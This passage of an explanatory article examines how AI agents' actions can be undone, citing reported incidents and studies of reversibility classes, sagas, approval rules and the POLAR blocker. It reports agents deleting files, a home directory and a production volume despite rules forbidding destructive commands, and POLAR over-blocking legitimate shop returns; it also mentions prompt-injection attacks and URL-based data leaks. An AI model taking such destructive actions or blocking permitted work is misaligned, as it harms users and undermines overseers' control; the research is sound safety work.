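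The agent apparently mistook the junctions for ordinary folders. A cleanup script followed them into the working files and deleted those as well. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the script to the agent. The deletion also ruined the project's Git repository, which recorded earlier versions, and the developer had no remote backup. SC Media UK names TechRadar as its source, so the two articles are a single unconfirmed account.

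In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) traces the claim to unnamed sources, who said that the production company had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. After an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor", and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports its denial that an agent was responsible.

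It is therefore unclear whether an agent did anything, let alone what it assumed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system failed but the raw footage survived. The loss of the edit was irreversible but not a dead end, because the producers can still cut the season again from that footage.

### Four kinds of action

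*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action, such as deleting unique data without a backup, has no remedy, or the remedy would require too many resources.

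Suppose an agent is organizing a dinner for Friday, and after it has taken four steps, its user moves the dinner to Saturday.

| Step | Class | What the change of date requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guests' dietary requirements | Changes nothing | Nothing |
| Save a guest list in a new file | Reversible | Nothing, since the list is still right |
| Reserve a restaurant for Friday | Compensable | Cancel and pay a €50 fee |
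| Pay a band €300, with no refunds, for Friday | Irreversible | Accept the loss of €300 |

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for such changes. The agent looks for its earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that step, undoes what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. Here it keeps the guest list, cancels the restaurant and reports that the band's money is gone.

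They prove that, under some assumptions, this rule minimizes the cost of remedies and discarded work. But the proof considers only options that return to an earlier point and undo everything after it. If the agent had ordered a birthday cake after reserving the restaurant, the rule would require it to cancel the cake too, even if the bakery could deliver it on Saturday.

The researchers' test, StreamBench, has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Partway through, the user makes a request that contradicts something the agent has already done. The researchers ran each method 144 times with the model DeepSeek-V3, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

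| Response to the change | Quality | Discarded steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue under the new request without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict produced about the same quality as starting again and discarded far less work, but it used about 17% more text tokens. With the weaker model GPT-4o-mini, it scored only 0.03 points higher than undoing nothing.

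Zhai and colleagues also use the share of available tools that change nothing or are reversible to measure how hard a task is to revise. They infer that if a quarter of the tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of the agent's actions are too, on average. That doesn't follow, because an agent may read a hundred files for every payment it makes.

### Saving a copy first

An agent can often make a change reversible by saving a copy beforehand. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action restorable when it meets three conditions. The agent must have a complete record of the earlier state, it must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. By this definition, the April deletion was not restorable for the agent, even though the data was recovered, because the recovery required Railway's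 staff.

Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after a person had also edited it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the person's work every time. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the person's if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. The third method restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it never destroyed anyone's work but often left the agent's edit in place.

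In a small database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table, which also deleted the new row. Because the database was back in its original state, this counts as a success under the planning definition of reversibility. When other people are working in the same system, an undo also has to preserve what they have done since the original action.

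Even standard undo commands can depend on conditions that aren't obvious. In Git, a commit records a new version of a project, and a soft reset normally removes the latest commit. But in these tests, if the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions, the reset did not restore the information about the unfinished merge. And if a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's.

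### Compensating for a step

When an agent can't restore the old state, it can prepare remedies instead. The idea comes from databases, where Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each one with an action that makes up for it. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the remedies for the third, second and first, in that order.

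SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), applies this to language models. *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), describes the system as creating the remedies while it sets up the job and running them in reverse order after a failure. For the dinner, it would plan how to cancel the reservation before making it. It would find no remedy for paying the band, which is useful to know before paying.

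A remedy for an error is another action, and it can go wrong in the same ways. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo an error deleted the user's home directory, which it had mistaken for a temporary backup.

### Putting off the irreversible step

The agent can also leave irreversible steps until last. If it waits to pay the band until the user has confirmed the date, a change of date before then costs €50 instead of €350. If one user in ten changes the date, this saves €30 per dinner on average. But another customer may book the band while the agent waits.

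Services can build in a delay too. After the April incident, Railway extended its 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs, so users can now cancel them before the data is lost. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough time. Railway also offers staged changes, which take effect only after someone reviews and applies them.

In code that Abdelwahab published to show how Railway schedules deletions, a request that lacks certain information, such as who made it, deletes the volume immediately. A safer default would delay every deletion unless the request explicitly asks for it to be immediate.

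A delay before an action becomes permanent helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. How much it helps also depends on the service, since an agent can't recall a message once the recipient has read it.

### Asking a person

Crane's agent had been told to ask, and the rules it quoted in its explanation forbade destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user requested them. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop actions which might destroy production environments. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory, and that any service receiving a dangerous request should require a confirmation the agent can't supply itself, such as a reply to a text message. This seems right, especially since agents rarely mention a risk before taking an unsafe action.

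The difficulty is deciding when to ask. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes, four of which match those of Zhai and colleagues. The other covers actions whose effects are hard to recover from, for example because a person has to help. By default, their program asks before any action classed as compensable or worse. It treats every tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible, much as a safe action model excludes actions that never appear in the records.

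The researchers tested this on records of 2,158 earlier runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link it to a particular action in 29 of them. They counted how often each rule would have made the agent stop and ask.

| When to ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
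|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check for leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

Once the agent has read any data, the leak check treats any action that could send information to an unapproved destination as irreversible. This includes opening a web page, because the address can carry private data to the site's owner. If opening a page counts as ordinary reading, the program loses all 11 of its extra catches and catches 18, the same as the simpler rule.

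Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of requests. The program would have sent about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without one. At that rate, 1,000 runs a day would produce about 1,575 requests, which would take one person 13 hours to answer at 30 seconds each. Someone answering that many will probably stop reading them carefully. Saving copies of files removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

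Limiting what an agent can do takes less of people's time than having them approve its actions. If the token used in April had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion without anyone having to review it.

### Refusing automatically

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, refuses actions without asking anyone. An expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed or compensated for. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a remedy that leaves some loss scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no sequence.

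The researchers tested six models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telephone company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and company. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Airline, unguarded | Airline, with POLAR | Shop, unguarded | Shop, with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
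| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

POLAR helped weaker models in the airline tasks, where they often made wrong changes, but mostly did harm in the shop tasks. There it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which many customers contact a shop to request. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method, tested alongside POLAR, improved results in 7 of the 18 combinations.

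Reasoning about reversibility may not have produced even the gains at the airline. In a separate test, the researchers removed every kind of undo except exact inverses. The airline's notes listed none of those, so POLAR refused almost every change. This version improved task scores by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking nearly every change worked as well as judging which actions the agent could undo, though the task scores don't measure how much harm either version prevented.

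### What the labels leave out

All these methods depend on correct labels, but people disagree about what the labels should be. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, only 75 kept their draft label, and 67 moved to a more serious class. These changes don't give an error rate for the draft, because Sufi is one of the paper's authors and the new ratings also contained mistakes. But they suggest that an organization can't rely on a list of labels without checking it.

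The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Which classification is better depends on the message. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a dinner, but not if it contained someone's medical records.

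The right label can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three browsers restored text in a richer editor. Tools that run arbitrary commands are even harder to label, since the same tool can list a folder or erase a disk. Even a database query that appears only to read data may call a function that changes something.

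A sound plan requires a model that covers all such details, but a safe action model learned from logs covers only what the logs record. If the logs recorded a script safely deleting test environments, but not whether the folders contained junctions, the model would permit the deletion reported in September.
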